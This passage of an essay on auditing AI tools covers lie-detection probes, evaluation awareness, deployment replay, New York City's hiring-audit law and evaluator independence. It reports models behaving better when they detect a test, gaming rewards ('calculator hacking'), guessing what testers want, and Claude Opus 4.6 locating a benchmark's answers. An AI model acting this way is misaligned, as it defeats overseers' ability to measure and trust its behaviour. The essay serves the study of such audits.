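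The second task was to detect substituted responses. A classifier's developer sometimes replaced the real answer with the answer to a different input, and the probe had to distinguish these reports from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random dishonest response above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

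The probe scored about 0.5 when it saw only yes/no predictions, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. A "yes" is a plausible answer to most questions, so it doesn't look wrong. On average, seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With everything visible, the probe scored about 0.69, which still makes it a weak detector. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

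An organisation auditing its own tool can often avoid this problem by taking stored outputs directly from the live system, so that they don't pass through a developer who could substitute something else.

The third task used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had the instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The average AUROC scores were roughly:

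| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer was worth slightly more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An owner who refuses to reveal any internals could therefore partly compensate by supplying more transcripts. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could fully replace the missing layers, but in the substitution task some access was necessary no matter how much data was available.

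These scores fell sharply on new kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something after a user stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. More transcripts usually lowered scores on new lies slightly, probably because the probe learned details specific to the old ones.

The drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.67 is worse in practice than it looks. If the auditor can tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest answers and the detector's scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 catches about 4%.

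### What small classifiers can't show

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five inputs and learned from artificial data. A model that processes a 50-page interview is much larger and more varied, so the exact numbers won't carry over. The general reasoning probably will, because a fairness gap depends on a model's outputs, whatever its size.

The probes also had advantages that a real auditor's wouldn't. The researchers trained them on more than 1,000 similar classifiers whose fairness gaps or substitutions were already known. The charts of tradeoffs between resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so a single run would usually do worse. But a better method might get more from the same resources, and Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a minimum.

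The lie detector is also designed to detect lying, which is rare in language-model analytics. A model that overlooks the second arrest in an asylum interview has made a mistake but hasn't lied, and there may be no internal sign that it "knew" about the arrest.

### Evaluation awareness

An audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. (The term implies nothing about consciousness.)

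Suppose a tool leaves an important fact out of 20% of its summaries in ordinary use, but out of only 5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the auditor's test cases, the audit will measure:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

As with a badly chosen sample, checking more cases would not correct this figure.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that this makes testing before release less reliable. The simplest way to measure this ability is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models in 2025 did better than chance at this but worse than a simple human baseline. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose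 of a safety test.

Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its answer or written reasoning. Researchers with white-box access can also look for a pattern of activations that separates tests from ordinary conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared these two measures on six open models. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge found no mention of a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers,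 and the prompts with the most test-like activations were barely more likely to produce a mention.

A model can therefore register that something looks like a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions will miss those cases. Some of the separation found by the internal measure may reflect differences in style and subject, because the test prompts came from published benchmarks, which differ from ordinary chats in both.

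### Does it change what models do?

The best evidence on whether behaviour under test can be trusted comes from experiments that change what a model is told about its situation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of what the test measured substantially improved the results, and a wrong one substantially worsened them.

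A model's guess about what the tester wants may affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. An episode from *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, fits this. A model noted that its surroundings were simulated and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better behaved than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on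 a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. It doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Other evidence linking awareness to behaviour is only correlational. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes.

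Developers' own reports leave unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

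All these studies concern safety tests, agents or robots, and none shows that a model labels consultation responses more carefully when it suspects an audit. The risk is probably small for routine labelling, because a test case looks much like any other response. It is probably greater when auditors write artificial cases or plant strange errors.

### Making a test more like real use

The simplest remedy is to sample outputs that the model has already produced. If an auditor picks 200 of last month's summaries at random, the model could not have treated those cases differently, because it wrote them before anyone had chosen them. This is a strong argument for auditing live outputs, but the errors may already have harmed some people by the time the auditor finds them. Live samples also contain few examples of rare situations.

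Replaying old cases through a new model avoids the delay. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The replayed conversations produced about as much evaluation awareness as real traffic, and far less than standard tests.

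The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where a comparison with OpenAI's existing tests was possible, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. But Williams and colleagues' forecasts of rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming rewards. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

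Most of the large errors arose because the simulation didn't match the live system, especially when the model used tools. A department replaying old consultation responses would have less trouble, since its model only reads text. The department would still need to use the same prompt and file conversion as the live tool, and would need permission to reuse people's data.

Auditors can also make artificial tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes cues in the surroundings, such as an obviously fake database, from cues in the task itself. Better simulation removes only the first kind. The paper cites research on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost zero. Crude tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as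 better.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks whether safety tests are realistic enough by comparing how often its model mentions being tested during them with how often it does so in live traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring, but Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that such counts miss a lot.

Telling a model that a case is real doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were dealing with real users still put the chance of a test at 15–55%. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the public benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers, so auditors should keep their test cases and reference labels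 private.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also steer it, by adjusting the activations linked to tests, and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to write code differently in tests. Steering its activations towards real use reduced the difference, so the technique worked in a case where the answer was already known. But the paper also cites research in which steering changed different models' behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. An unexpected result could therefore reveal hidden behaviour or be a side effect of the steering.

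### What happened when a city required audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers many kinds of automated tool, not just language models. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. "Independent" means that the auditor has no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires the auditor.

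The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement. Employers can decide this without telling anyone. They might also keep unfavourable audits private, so the published results may be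 better than typical.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law did make some unflattering results public.

However, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/120 and the ratio 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled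 the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits also had more basic problems. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random, so those results did not measure the tool. The law also lets employers share an audit based on pooled data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

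The city did little to find these faults. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relies on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

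Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring software because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because the human recruiters who took over don't need a bias audit.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws create a central public register, keep old audits available and require each report to identify the version of the tool. A register would be more useful if it also listed every employer that uses such a tool, including those that think they are exempt, so that outsiders could see which audits were missing. Goyal and colleagues point to other laws on audits and related assessments in California and the European Union, and to a bill in the US Congress that would require audits of leading AI companies.

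### Who counts as independent?

The current debate about auditor standards mostly concerns the companies that build the most powerful models. In September 2026, several of these companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should control what they write, and should disclose their methods, access and any conflicts of interest.

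These are sensible minimum conditions, but they leave gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, for not covering evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies or pending job offers from them. AEF-1 also doesn't address the possibility that an evaluator will soften a report to keep its access next time. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how staff and money move between the forum's members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on some evaluators. Such ties are a reason for closer scrutiny, but they don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. Banning everyone with industry experience would also exclude many of the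 people who know how to do the work.

Control over publication may matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but Reuters' sources said the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

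OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Embedded evaluators see more but depend on the company's goodwill, while outsiders with less access can be blunter. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest using both. Outsiders who can run many queries can measure differences between groups, and a few people with deeper access can look for substituted answers or hidden behaviour.

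Independence should be easier to arrange for a government department's labelling or summarising tool, because the auditor mainly needs outputs, source documents and logs. An inspectorate could assign auditors in rotation and pay them from its own budget, so that they wouldn't lose their next contract over a harsh report. The auditor would draw the sample, and the department could remove personal details from the report but not findings.
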